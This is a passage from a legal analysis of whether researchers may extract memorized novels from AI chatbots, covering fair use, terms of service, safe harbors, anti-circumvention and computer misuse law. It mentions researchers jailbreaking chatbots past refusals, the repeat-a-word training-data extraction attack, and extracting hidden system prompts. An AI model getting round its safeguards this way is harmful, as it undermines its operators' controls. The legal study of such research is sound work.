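Two judges disagree about whether a fair purpose can excuse downloading a pirated book, which matters to a team that uses a pirated reference copy. Alsup doubted that anyone could justify downloading a pirated book that they could have bought. He called such copying "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the person immediately uses the copy for a fair purpose and then deletes it, and he specifically mentioned research on facts in a book as one such purpose. Chhabria thought that a download should be judged by its ultimate purpose, so Meta's downloads were transformative because Meta had downloaded the books for a transformative use.

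Neither view binds other courts. Alsup's remark was not necessary to his decision, because Anthropic had also kept the pirated books as a permanent general library. The Copyright Office took a middle position that knowingly using pirated works weighs against fair use but does not by itself rule it out.

Ahmed and colleagues, whose reference texts came from Books3, have a good defence under Chhabria's approach and a poor one under Alsup's. Downloading by torrent adds another risk, because the software may upload pieces of the files to other people. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* accused Meta of distributing their books this way, and Chhabria's ruling left that claim undecided. A team can avoid these risks by buying the book. If the book is not for sale and no library will lend it, the team has a better excuse, because Alsup's objection concerned books that people could have obtained lawfully.

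Posting whole transcripts is harder to defend than any copying inside the laboratory. In 2024 the Second Circuit ruled against the Internet Archive, a non-profit that had lent out scans of whole books for free, because the scans served the same purpose as the originals. A nearly complete novel extracted from a chatbot would serve that purpose too, even with a few wrong words. Research would give a team a reason to make the transcript, but not to release all of it to the public.

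Short excerpts are much safer. The 16% in the Google case consisted of scattered snippets, and the same share of a novel in one piece could be several chapters, so 16% is not a safe allowance. Even a few hundred words can be too many. *The Nation* magazine lost in the Supreme Court in 1985 after quoting about 300 words of Gerald Ford's memoirs, although it had obtained the manuscript before publication and printed the passages readers most wanted. An auditor who quotes a paragraph from a novel to illustrate a match is using a book that is already published and is not picking out the passages readers most want.

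Full transcripts can probably go to reviewers who agree to use them only for checking. In the Google case, the Second Circuit let Google give each library digital copies of the books that library had supplied. A reviewer who already owns the novel is in a similar position to those libraries. Alsup stressed that Google and the libraries had protected their copies with both technical measures and legal agreements, so a team has good reason to use both.

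If the novel's owner commissions the audit for a lawsuit, the team needs to rely on fair use only for control books that belong to other publishers. Unlike the British exception, fair use does not require a non-commercial purpose, and courts have been lenient about copying for litigation. In 2003 an appeals court held that lawyers in a custody dispute made fair use of an entire unpublished manuscript by submitting it as evidence. The experts in *Kadrey* were preparing evidence when they prompted Llama for the authors' books, and Chhabria relied on their results.

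The payment might make the work commercial, which counts against the team on the first factor, but the fourth factor would still favor the team because the control books lose no sales. A commissioned audit is therefore legally safer in the United States than in Britain. However, the other side will point out who paid for it, which weakens its credibility.

### Verdicts for the five steps

These verdicts assume that a university team has bought the paperback, keeps its files secure and has not lied to get access:

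| Step | Verdict in the United States | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference copy | Very probably fair | Using a pirated copy |
| 2. Opening passage | Very probably fair | Sending much more than the opening |
| 3. Continuation | Probably fair | Extracting far more than the research needs |
| 4. Storage and comparison | Probably fair | Keeping the text for people to read |
| 5a. Figures and short quotations | Very probably lawful | Quoting long passages |
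| 5b. Full transcripts for reviewers | Probably fair | Sharing without restrictions |
| 5c. Full transcripts posted openly | Probably unlawful | The owner's permission |

At step 3, the owner might easily show that the team made the copy. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that when a customer pressed a button to record a television program on a cable company's equipment, the customer made the copy. By analogy, the person who types the prompt makes the chatbot's copy. The team could reply that the customer chose a program from a broadcast, whereas the AI company had put the novel into its own model. Who made the copy matters less than it does in the EU, because fair use can cover the continuation even if the team made it.

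A newspaper or a commercial audit firm would have a somewhat weaker case on the first factor, but Google and the company behind Turnitin were businesses too, and both won. These conclusions cover only claims by the novel's copyright owner, not the AI company's contract or any digital lock on an e-book.

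## Terms of service that forbid extraction

An AI company that holds no rights in a novel its model has memorized can still sue researchers who extract the text, for breaching the contract they accepted when they opened their account. Copyright exceptions don't defeat that claim unless a contract override rule makes the company's terms unenforceable. Legislators wrote most of these rules to restrain publishers and other copyright owners, and courts have not settled whether they also restrain an AI company that doesn't own the copyright.

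### What the companies forbid

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails or evading a ban. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive. Google's were vague and spread over several documents, so it was hard to tell which ones applied. The comparison does not cover clauses on extraction, which differ in ways that matter to an auditor.

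OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibits "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output", where Output means anything the chatbot replies. A script that sends prompts and saves the answers breaks this rule, though typing the prompts and copying the answers by hand arguably doesn't. OpenAI's contract for businesses and developers is less strict. Its May 2025 version prohibits extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services". Since developers pay for the programming interface (API) so that their software can receive text, saving the replies to ordinary requests seems to be permitted.

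Anthropic's terms are similar. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibits harvesting data from its services, as well as automated access without an API key. API customers have a separate contract. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces restrictions from that contract, which concern competing products and reverse engineering. A team that wants to automate its audit is therefore safer using the API than the app. Google is an exception because its 2025 terms for the Gemini API barred customers from trying to extract the service's underlying data or models, which nearly describes a memorization audit.

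OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid reverse engineering, except where the law protects it. Under OpenAI's business contract, reverse engineering includes "model extraction or stealing attacks", but machine learning researchers use that phrase for copying the model itself, not for recovering its training text. OpenAI also forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services. The team could argue that training data is used to make the model but is not a component of it. That argument would be harder to make if the team also relied on the Munich court's finding that memorized text is in the weights. Courts in many countries interpret an ambiguous standard term against the company that drafted it, which would help the team.

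The rules on bypassing safeguards are much clearer. OpenAI forbids bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking without the company's prior authorization; the current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Google's general terms have banned jailbreaking since 2024 except in its own testing programs, and xAI's 2025 policy made an exception for its official red team, the people it asks to attack its models. A team that jailbreaks a chatbot to get past a refusal, as Ahmed and colleagues did with two of their four models, could hardly argue that it had complied with such terms.

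The 2025 terms of DeepSeek, the Chinese company in the comparison, let users apply outputs to academic research and to training other models, a use that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict. A dispute with DeepSeek would be heard in Hangzhou, as Davidson and colleagues note, and one with xAI in Texas. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of many of its models, so an auditor can test those without accepting the terms of its chatbot.

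Davidson and colleagues conclude that independent research on breaching guardrails, though important, would violate the companies' terms. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under ethical oversight.

Companies have a good reason for some of these clauses. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. An audit of one book can involve a similar number, so a company that looks only at request volume could mistake an auditor for a competitor.

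### What a breach could cost

OpenAI's business contract makes customers who break its restrictions liable for indirect losses, including lost profits. It generally limits that liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the limit does not apply to wilful misconduct. OpenAI could argue that a planned jailbreak is wilful misconduct. It would still have to prove a loss, and a few hundred paid requests cause little loss.

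The larger risk may be that the novelist sues the company over text the team extracted, and the company then asks the team to pay. OpenAI makes users responsible for ensuring that outputs do not violate the law. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, surveyed the terms of 86 AI tools and found that virtually all require users to indemnify the company, meaning to cover its losses. OpenAI's European terms impose an indemnity only on businesses and organisations, which would include a university.

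### OpenAI's accusation against *The New York Times*

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing text from its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that getting these results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, a bug, and deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. The *Times* said it had only used the product to look for evidence of copying, by prompting the model with the openings of its own articles, as the imaginary team does at step 2.

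OpenAI made the accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of the lawsuit, but it based the motion on other legal grounds, such as that some claims were too old. Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in April 2025. He cited the "numerous" examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles as a reason to let the *Times* pursue its claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by users. He did not decide whether the newspaper had broken OpenAI's terms.

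The episode is mildly encouraging for auditors. American civil courts do not normally exclude evidence just because someone broke a contract to get it, and the judge relied on the examples at that early stage despite the breach. But he was not ruling on a contract claim, so his decision does not protect a team that OpenAI sues for breach. The number of attempts could still matter at trial if the question is how often ordinary users receive copied articles.

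### How a contract override rule works

A contract override rule works as a defence. If the company sued the team for saving the chatbot's replies, the team would have to show that a copyright exception permits the copies and that the term takes this permission away. The court would then refuse to enforce the term to that extent and leave the rest of the contract in force.

In the EU, Article 7(1) of the 2019 copyright directive makes unenforceable "any contractual provision contrary to the exceptions" in Articles 3, 5 and 6, which cover research, teaching and the preservation of cultural heritage. OpenAI states in its European terms that it does not intend them to restrict statutory rights that a contract cannot exclude. This helps researchers only if Article 7(1) gives them such a right against OpenAI.

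The team's best argument is that Article 7(1) refers to "any" provision, without mentioning who wrote it. A practical argument also supports this reading. University libraries often get books and articles from aggregators, which distribute works for many publishers and may own no copyright in them. If the rule applied only to copyright owners, a publisher could leave the aggregator to impose the ban on mining, and Article 3 would be of little use.

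The company would reply that its terms protect a service, not a work. The team remains free to scan the novel, analyse it and compare it with any text it likes. Article 3 removes the copyright owner's power to object to copying, but it does not entitle anyone to use a chatbot however they please. Article 3(3) lets even copyright owners protect the security and integrity of the networks where they host works, provided that their measures go no further than necessary.

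The aggregator example is only a partial answer, because an aggregator supplies works with the owners' permission and an AI company does not offer its chatbot as a source of novels. Each side is probably right about different clauses. A ban on saving output forbids the copying that Article 3 permits at step 4, whatever the company's reason for the ban. A ban on jailbreaking does not forbid copying, and it applies equally to someone who wants instructions for making a weapon. A court could reasonably refuse to enforce the ban on saving output against a university but enforce the ban on jailbreaking. It would probably also enforce limits on the number of requests, unless the company had set them so low that no one could do research.

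National law may narrow the rule. Under Section 60g of Germany's Copyright Act, the *rightholder* cannot rely on an agreement that restricts the permitted uses. An AI company that does not hold the rights to the novel could argue that this section does not stop it from enforcing its terms. The team would have to persuade a German court to read the section in line with the broader wording of the directive, and there are limits to how far a court can depart from the wording of a national statute.

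The governing law and the forum for disputes also depend on which contract applies. OpenAI's European consumer terms apply the law of the user's home country and let either side go to the local courts. For "commercial or business use", however, an addendum substitutes California law and the courts of San Francisco. It is unclear whether university research counts as business use. The contract for European API customers applies Irish law but sends most disputes to private arbitration. An arbitrator generally cannot refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice, so a dispute under that contract might never produce a ruling on Article 7(1).

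### *Ryanair v PR Aviation*

The company's best precedent is the Court of Justice's 2015 ruling in Ryanair v PR Aviation. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared low-cost airlines' prices, using data it took automatically from sites including Ryanair's. To search Ryanair's site, visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. PR Aviation relied on the EU's Database Directive, which gives lawful users of a database certain rights and voids contract terms that take those rights away.

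The Dutch courts had treated Ryanair's data as protected by neither copyright nor the special EU database right. The Court of Justice held that the directive therefore did not apply to the database. Neither the exceptions nor the override rule applied, so Ryanair could impose whatever restrictions national contract law allowed. As a result, a company with an unprotected database can restrict its users more than a company with a protected one. The Court saw no contradiction in this, because the owner of a protected database has rights against everybody without needing a contract.

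An AI company that invokes the Ryanair ruling is only partly in Ryanair's position. Like Ryanair, it has no copyright in the material it wants to restrict and relies only on its contract. But nobody had a relevant right in Ryanair's data, so there was nothing for an exception to limit. Here the novel is protected, the team would infringe without an exception, and Article 3 plainly applies to the reference copy and probably to the saved output. The court did not hold that an override rule stops applying when a third party owns the protected right.

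*Ryanair* is much more useful to OpenAI when an extraction fails. If the chatbot makes up its own continuation, the reply contains none of the novelist's work, and OpenAI assigns whatever rights it has in outputs to the user. The team then probably needs no copyright exception to save the reply, so under *Ryanair* it cannot rely on a rule that overrides the contractual ban. Read literally, Article 7(1) would protect the team's automated saving only when the model reproduces the novel. A court could avoid this absurd result by asking whether the ban in general obstructs the mining of protected works, instead of judging it reply by reply.

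### Auditors who rely on Article 4

Journalists and commercial audit firms have no such argument, because Article 7(1) leaves out Article 4. The omission is deliberate. Article 4 lets copyright owners opt out of mining, and the directive's preamble mentions contracts and the terms of a website or service as ways of doing so. Voiding contractual bans on mining would have cancelled many of these opt-outs.

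That reason doesn't apply to an AI company, because the company cannot reserve a novelist's rights. If a novel's copyright owner has not opted out, a journalist who mines the novel can still rely on Article 4 against the owner. But the directive does not stop the AI company from enforcing its own ban on extraction, so the journalist could defeat the owner's copyright claim and still be liable to the company for breach of contract over the same saved transcript.

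Consumer law might help some outside researchers. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined six chatbots' terms from an EU consumer's position in *Terms of (Ab)Use*. They found that the companies made users responsible for outputs without giving them information about the model or control over it, and argued that the terms may be unfair under EU law. An unfair term does not bind a consumer. However, EU law defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession, which excludes an audit firm and probably a journalist at work. A hobbyist who tests a chatbot at home has a better claim to this protection.

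### Whether US copyright law displaces the terms

The United States has no rule that voids contract terms forbidding fair use, so an auditor has to argue that federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, the state contract law the company relies on. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and courts can also set aside state-law claims that obstruct the Act's purposes.

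In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, held that federal law preempted X's claims over the copying and sale of its users' public posts. Bright Data had collected and sold the posts, and X, formerly Twitter, sued for breach of its terms, which forbade scraping. The users owned the copyright in their posts, and X had only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup reasoned that allowing the claims would let X set up a private copyright system for material it did not own and stop people from making fair use of it.

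In 2022, the Second Circuit held that the lyrics website Genius could not use its terms of service to sue Google for copying transcriptions of songs that Genius did not own. An AI company that tries to stop a university from copying memorized passages may have an even weaker connection to the text, because it may not have a licence to it.

Other courts have been much more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the two are not equivalent. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have permitted the reverse engineering as fair use. In 2005 the Eighth Circuit did the same for the video game company Blizzard, whose customers had studied its software to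 build a rival game server.

In the last two cases the companies owned the software they were protecting. That distinction helps an auditor in a dispute over the novel's text, but not in one over the chatbot. Alsup treated X's complaints about access to its servers separately from its complaints about copied posts, and dismissed the access complaints because X had not adequately alleged harm. A claim that the team bypassed a safeguard resembles those access complaints. It concerns something other than copying, so preemption is unlikely to defeat it.

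The result may therefore depend on the clause and the court. A team sued in California for saving passages of the novel has a respectable preemption defence, though Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges. A team sued in Texas by xAI could not rely on Californian judges' views. A team sued for jailbreaking should expect any court to enforce the contract.

### The lawful access circle

A contract can also threaten the team's defence against the novelist. Several research exceptions require lawful access, which produces this sequence:

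1. The chatbot's terms forbid extraction.
2. The team extracts text anyway, so its access to that text is unlawful.
3. The exception requires lawful access and therefore does not apply.
4. The override rule protects only uses that the exception permits, so the ban stands.

If this reasoning were sound, an override rule would never void the terms it was written to void. An e-book seller could ban text mining and then argue that anyone who mined had broken the ban, and so lacked lawful access and could not challenge it. The mistake is to assume the ban is enforceable when deciding whether access was lawful. A court should first ask whether the team could lawfully reach the text without the ban. If it could, the exception applies and the override rule voids the ban.

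Singapore has written this solution into its law, so terms that section 187 makes void are ignored when deciding whether access is lawful. The EU directive doesn't say this, but a court that accepted the circular argument would make Article 7(1) pointless. European and British teams can also rely on a purchased copy of the book, since a chatbot's terms cannot make that copy unlawful to read. The circularity does not arise in Japanese or American law because neither makes lawful access a condition.

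Breaking the circle protects the team from the novelist, but it does not guarantee that the company's terms are void:

| Legal system | Can the ban defeat the defence against the novelist? | Can the company enforce the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, research exception | Probably not, if the team owns the book | Uncertain for saving text, probably yes for jailbreaks |
| EU, general TDM exception | Probably not, if the auditor owns the book | Probably yes, except against some consumers |
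| Singapore | No, if section 187 voids the ban | Arguably not for analysis, probably yes for jailbreaks |
| United Kingdom | Probably not, if the team owns the book | Arguably not for saving text, probably yes for jailbreaks |
| Japan | No | Probably yes |
| United States | Not by itself, but deception may count against fair use | Disputed for copying, probably yes for jailbreaks |

In Britain, section 29A makes any term that prevents the copying it permits unenforceable, whoever benefits from the term. But OpenAI's business contract applies Irish law to British customers, and section 29A, unlike Singapore's Act, has no rule to stop parties from avoiding it by choosing foreign law. A British university that uses the API might therefore have to argue about which country's override rule applies before getting to what that rule means.

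### Why account bans matter anyway

A rule that overrides these terms can defeat a lawsuit, but the company can still close the researchers' account. Doing so costs the company almost nothing and ends the audit immediately, while the researchers would need months and a lawyer to challenge the decision.

In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen got the image generator Midjourney to produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen, then banned the new accounts Southen opened to continue the tests. Around the same time, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output training data. After they published this result, ChatGPT began to answer such prompts with a warning that the prompts might violate OpenAI's terms.

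Companies give themselves wide powers to cut off access. Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation, and it forbids users from opening another account to get around a ban. In Europe, OpenAI promises to act "reasonably and objectively" and offers an appeal, but its grounds for cutting off access include use that could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI". Its business contract lets it suspend a customer to prevent a "Security Emergency", defined to include use that could reasonably lead to infringement of third-party rights or liability for OpenAI. A successful memorization audit could meet that definition even if the team had broken no other term.

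A ban can also affect people outside the team. If the researchers work through their university's business account, OpenAI can ask the university to suspend them, and it can limit the university's own access if the university breaks the contract. Administrators may be less willing than the researchers to take that risk. The team should at least use a separate account in its own name and save each reply as it arrives, because it may lose the chat history if the account is closed.

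Terms can deter research even if nobody enforces them. Newman and Sawicki cite earlier findings that unenforceable terms still discourage people from using their rights, so they suggest penalties for companies that overuse one-sided terms. The EU directive doesn't go that far. Article 7(1) makes a term unenforceable but does not require the company to delete it, so a university's lawyers may read the ban, find no court ruling on it, and tell the team not to proceed.

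### Safe harbors

The most direct remedy is a safe harbor, a company's advance promise not to penalize researchers who act in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, is the best-known proposal. It asks AI companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect them from losing their accounts, for instance by letting independent reviewers decide who counts as a genuine researcher. The technical safe harbor matters at least as much to an auditor, because a promise not to sue does little for a team that has lost its access.

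More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor in March 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) then argued to US policymakers that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. The earlier paper had found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated that finding a year later. It also said that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

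In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs in which firms invite outsiders to find security flaws, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026), a standard text for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith researchers from terms that would interfere with their work. The company also promises not to sue or report them, even for bypassing technical measures, and to say publicly that they acted in good faith if someone else sues them. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne modelled the statement partly on its earlier safe harbor for conventional security research.

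A memorization audit fits some of the conditions well. The statement covers testing for an "unintended outcome", and OpenAI has called memorization a rare bug. Researchers can also report their results to the company, as Ahmed and colleagues did voluntarily. But they must use what they learn "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the system or its users. This condition is harder to meet for a team that wants to know whether a company copied a novel, because the team is mainly checking the company's honesty about its training data. It is harder still for a team working for the novelist. The statement also lists exfiltrating sensitive data as conduct it may not cover, and a company might call its training data sensitive.

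The protection also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and only while its program is active. It does not bind third parties, so the novelist could still sue, and it does not expressly promise that the company will keep the researchers' accounts open.

None of the five companies in Davidson and colleagues' comparison is known to have adopted the statement for memorization audits by early December 2026. Their existing permissions are narrower. Anthropic permits security testing that it has authorized or that falls within a published disclosure program, and it relaxes some safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google said in 2023 that its reward program for AI flaws covered the extraction of sensitive, non-public training data but not of public information, so extracting a published novel would not qualify.

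The team can still ask for permission before any jailbreak, as Anthropic invites researchers to do in its policy. Written consent would solve most of the contract problem. But the company could refuse, attach conditions to publication, or block the prompts that make the model recite the novel before the team sends any. A team that plans to ask should therefore run its plain requests first, within the terms, and seek permission only for the jailbreaks.

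## Circumvention, computer misuse, trade secret and privacy law

Researchers whose copying is lawful under copyright law can still face claims under laws on digital locks, computer misuse, trade secrets and personal data. Data protection law gives rights to people whose details appear in extracted text, and neither the copyright owner nor the AI company can waive those rights for them.

### The US ban on bypassing digital locks

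Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if users must normally supply information, such as a password, or apply a process, such as decryption, with the copyright owner's authority to access the work. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or bypassing or disabling the measure, without that authority.

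Fair use may not excuse a violation of section 1201. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a copyright owner can win a case under that section without showing a link to infringement. The Federal Circuit had required such a link in 2004. A research team in California might therefore be liable for unlocking an e-book even if its copy of the text is fair use. Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

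Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumventing access controls, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban hinders lawful uses of a class of works, or is likely to within three years. The Librarian can't lift the separate bans on supplying circumvention tools, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out. A team with an exemption to unlock its own e-books therefore can't assume it may share its unlocking software.

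One current exemption helps with the reference copy at step 1 by letting researchers at non-profit universities unlock e-books to mine a corpus of literary works for scholarly research and teaching. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the conditions. The university must own each copy or hold a licence with no time limit, so annual subscriptions and e-books bought on a researcher's personal account do not qualify. It must also keep the files secure and describe how it does so to any copyright owner who reasonably asks. Researchers at other non-profit universities may use the corpus over a secure connection.

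The exemption does not cover journalists, independent researchers or audit firms. It is also unclear whether a single novel counts as a corpus, though a sound audit would use more than one book because it also needs controls. Scanning a paperback does not require the exemption, because there is no digital lock to circumvent.

The Register intends to recommend renewing this exemption, according to the Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2026). The Copyright Office told a publishers' association in a written reply that the exemption permits researchers to bypass locks to compile training datasets for AI models, according to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026). An exemption that covers building a training set should also cover checking a book against one model's output.

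### The 2024 request for an AI research exemption

In the 2024 rulemaking, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics asked for a wider exemption that would cover "trustworthiness" research, including research on infringing outputs. The wider exemption would have covered at least some memorization audits. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of research into AI safety. Groups representing app developers, the entertainment industry and the companies behind DVD encryption opposed the petition.

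The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the proposed exemption. On 28 October 2024, the Librarian adopted final rules based on her recommendations, published in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful, and thought that all four fair use factors would favor it if the question arose. But an exemption has to solve a problem that section 1201 causes. She found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, since a company can suspend an account whether or not section 1201 applies. The researchers also gave no example of a study that anyone had dropped because of the section.

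She then considered each kind of safeguard and concluded that section 1201 probably did not apply to what the researchers were doing:

| Safeguard | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|
| Account requirement | A login is an access control, but most district courts have held that someone who signs in with valid credentials does not circumvent it, even without permission to use them |
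| Rate limit | It makes users refrain from sending requests and does not require them to supply information or apply a process to get in |
| Refusal or content filter | Users need no key to get an answer, and the evidence did not show that the system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt |

Breaking into someone else's account would be different, and Perlmutter added that she was not condoning breaches of the companies' terms. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

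The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. Developers often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt. In NTIA's view, a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract instructions the model was trained to withhold has circumvented an access control. An AI company could try to extend this argument to a model trained not to recite books.

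The extension has a weakness that neither agency discussed. Section 1201 protects measures that operate with the copyright owner's authority, and the AI company does not own the novel. The company may own the copyright in its software, but extracting a chapter of the novel gives the user no access to that software. The DVD encryption groups that opposed the exemption similarly argued that getting past a safety guardrail gives no more or less access to the underlying work. The company's argument would be stronger if it had licensed the novel from a publisher that required a filter, because the filter would then have the owner's authority.

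The refusal leaves auditors without an exemption. The Register's reasoning helps them, but a court could disagree with it, and she relied on a record that she called thin on some points. If a court counted each of 300 prompts as a separate act, the damages would be between $60,000 and $750,000. The court must waive damages for a non-profit university that proves it had no reason to believe it was breaking the ban. The Register's published reasoning is good evidence that the university had no such reason, at least for ordinary prompts.

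Companies are also testing how broadly section 1201 applies online. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 lawsuit over the scraping of its search results, though Google may refile, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page. Reddit has sued several companies on a similar theory, even though its users own the copyright in their posts. A win for either company would make it easier for AI companies to bring such claims over material they do not own. Stoltz (2026), in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, notes that researchers and journalists need to be able to analyze the huge volume of online material.

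### The tenth rulemaking

The next round of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office published a notice that sorts the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must file their comments and evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. Hearings will follow in the spring.

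None of the classes named in press reports concerns AI research. Gayed mentions captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* describes petitions for replacement copies of films. Petitions closed on 24 August, so if the remaining classes don't cover AI research either, auditors will have to wait for the rulemaking after this one.

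The Register intends to recommend renewing the exemption for good-faith security research, but that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system operator's authorization, and an audit team usually has neither for a company's servers. In 2024 NTIA asked the Register to read "security flaw" as including biased or infringing outputs. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand the exemption. She also said she would have significant reservations about any exemption for research on third parties' servers that the researchers have no right to access. A future petition for AI auditors would have to overcome that objection.

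### Digital locks in the European Union

The EU's counterpart to section 1201 is Article 6 of the 2001 copyright directive (the InfoSoc Directive). It requires member states to provide legal protection against anyone who circumvents an effective technical measure and knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing so.

A TDM exception does not entitle a team to break a lock itself. Instead, Article 6(4) requires member states to make sure that rightholders give people the means to use certain exceptions if they do not do so voluntarily. Article 7(2) of the 2019 copyright directive applies this rule to both mining exceptions, without the older restriction that excluded works supplied online on agreed contractual terms. A team that has lawful access to a locked e-book can therefore ask the publisher for a usable copy, and in Germany a research team can sue for one. A lawsuit over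 one novel would make little sense when the team can scan the paperback, but the rule could matter for a large collection of e-books.

Unlike the contract override rule, this rule also helps a journalist relying on Article 4. It may help little in practice, because a publisher that locks its e-books can also opt out of Article 4, and the journalist would then have no exception on which to base a demand for access.

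Some groups want researchers to be allowed to bypass technical locks directly. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written for a European Commission consultation in October, proposes a mandatory research exception that neither contracts nor technical measures could override. It also proposes a right to make research datasets public so that others can reproduce the results. Depending on its wording, this right might let audit teams share more of their transcripts.

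A chatbot's refusal to continue a novel is probably not a protected measure under Article 6 in most cases. The article covers technology designed to prevent acts that the *rightholder* has not authorised, and a measure is effective only if rightholders use it to control the use of their work. But the AI company decides what its chatbot refuses. Many refusals also come from general safety training that deals with weapons or fraud rather than copyright.

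The company would have a better argument about a filter built to stop its chatbot from reproducing protected books. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a protected measure can be partly in the game console instead of entirely in the game. By analogy, a filter on the company's servers might protect a novel stored in the model's weights, if a court accepts the Munich ruling that memorized text is a copy. The company would still have to show that the filter operates on the rightholder's behalf, which a licence agreement might prove. Without one, the team could reply that the company installed the filter to protect itself from lawsuits.

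The company's software has separate, narrower protection under the EU's Software Directive, which targets people who circulate tools for removing a program's protection or possess such tools for commercial purposes. A university team does neither of these things by typing prompts.

### Computer misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a police database in exchange for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database and had only misused his access. A person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or other areas of a computer that are off limits to them.

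An audit team with a valid account is in a similar position. It is allowed to use the chatbot, and asking a forbidden question does not obviously count as entering an off-limits area. The company could argue that memorized text behind a refusal is off limits, but the Court expressly left open whether contracts and policies can put an area off limits, or only technical barriers can. A year earlier, a federal court in Washington had held that researchers who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles would not be committing a crime under the Act by breaching the sites' terms.

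The risk is higher once the AI company has closed a research team's account. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. To sue under the Act, the AI company would ordinarily have to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, such as the cost of investigating the access. A team whose account has been closed should talk to a lawyer before doing anything else.

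Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing for a flaw or vulnerability in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. Testing whether a company trained its model on a novel fits this definition badly. But the policy also says that breaching a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify charges, which is more useful to an auditor. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that bring civil suits.

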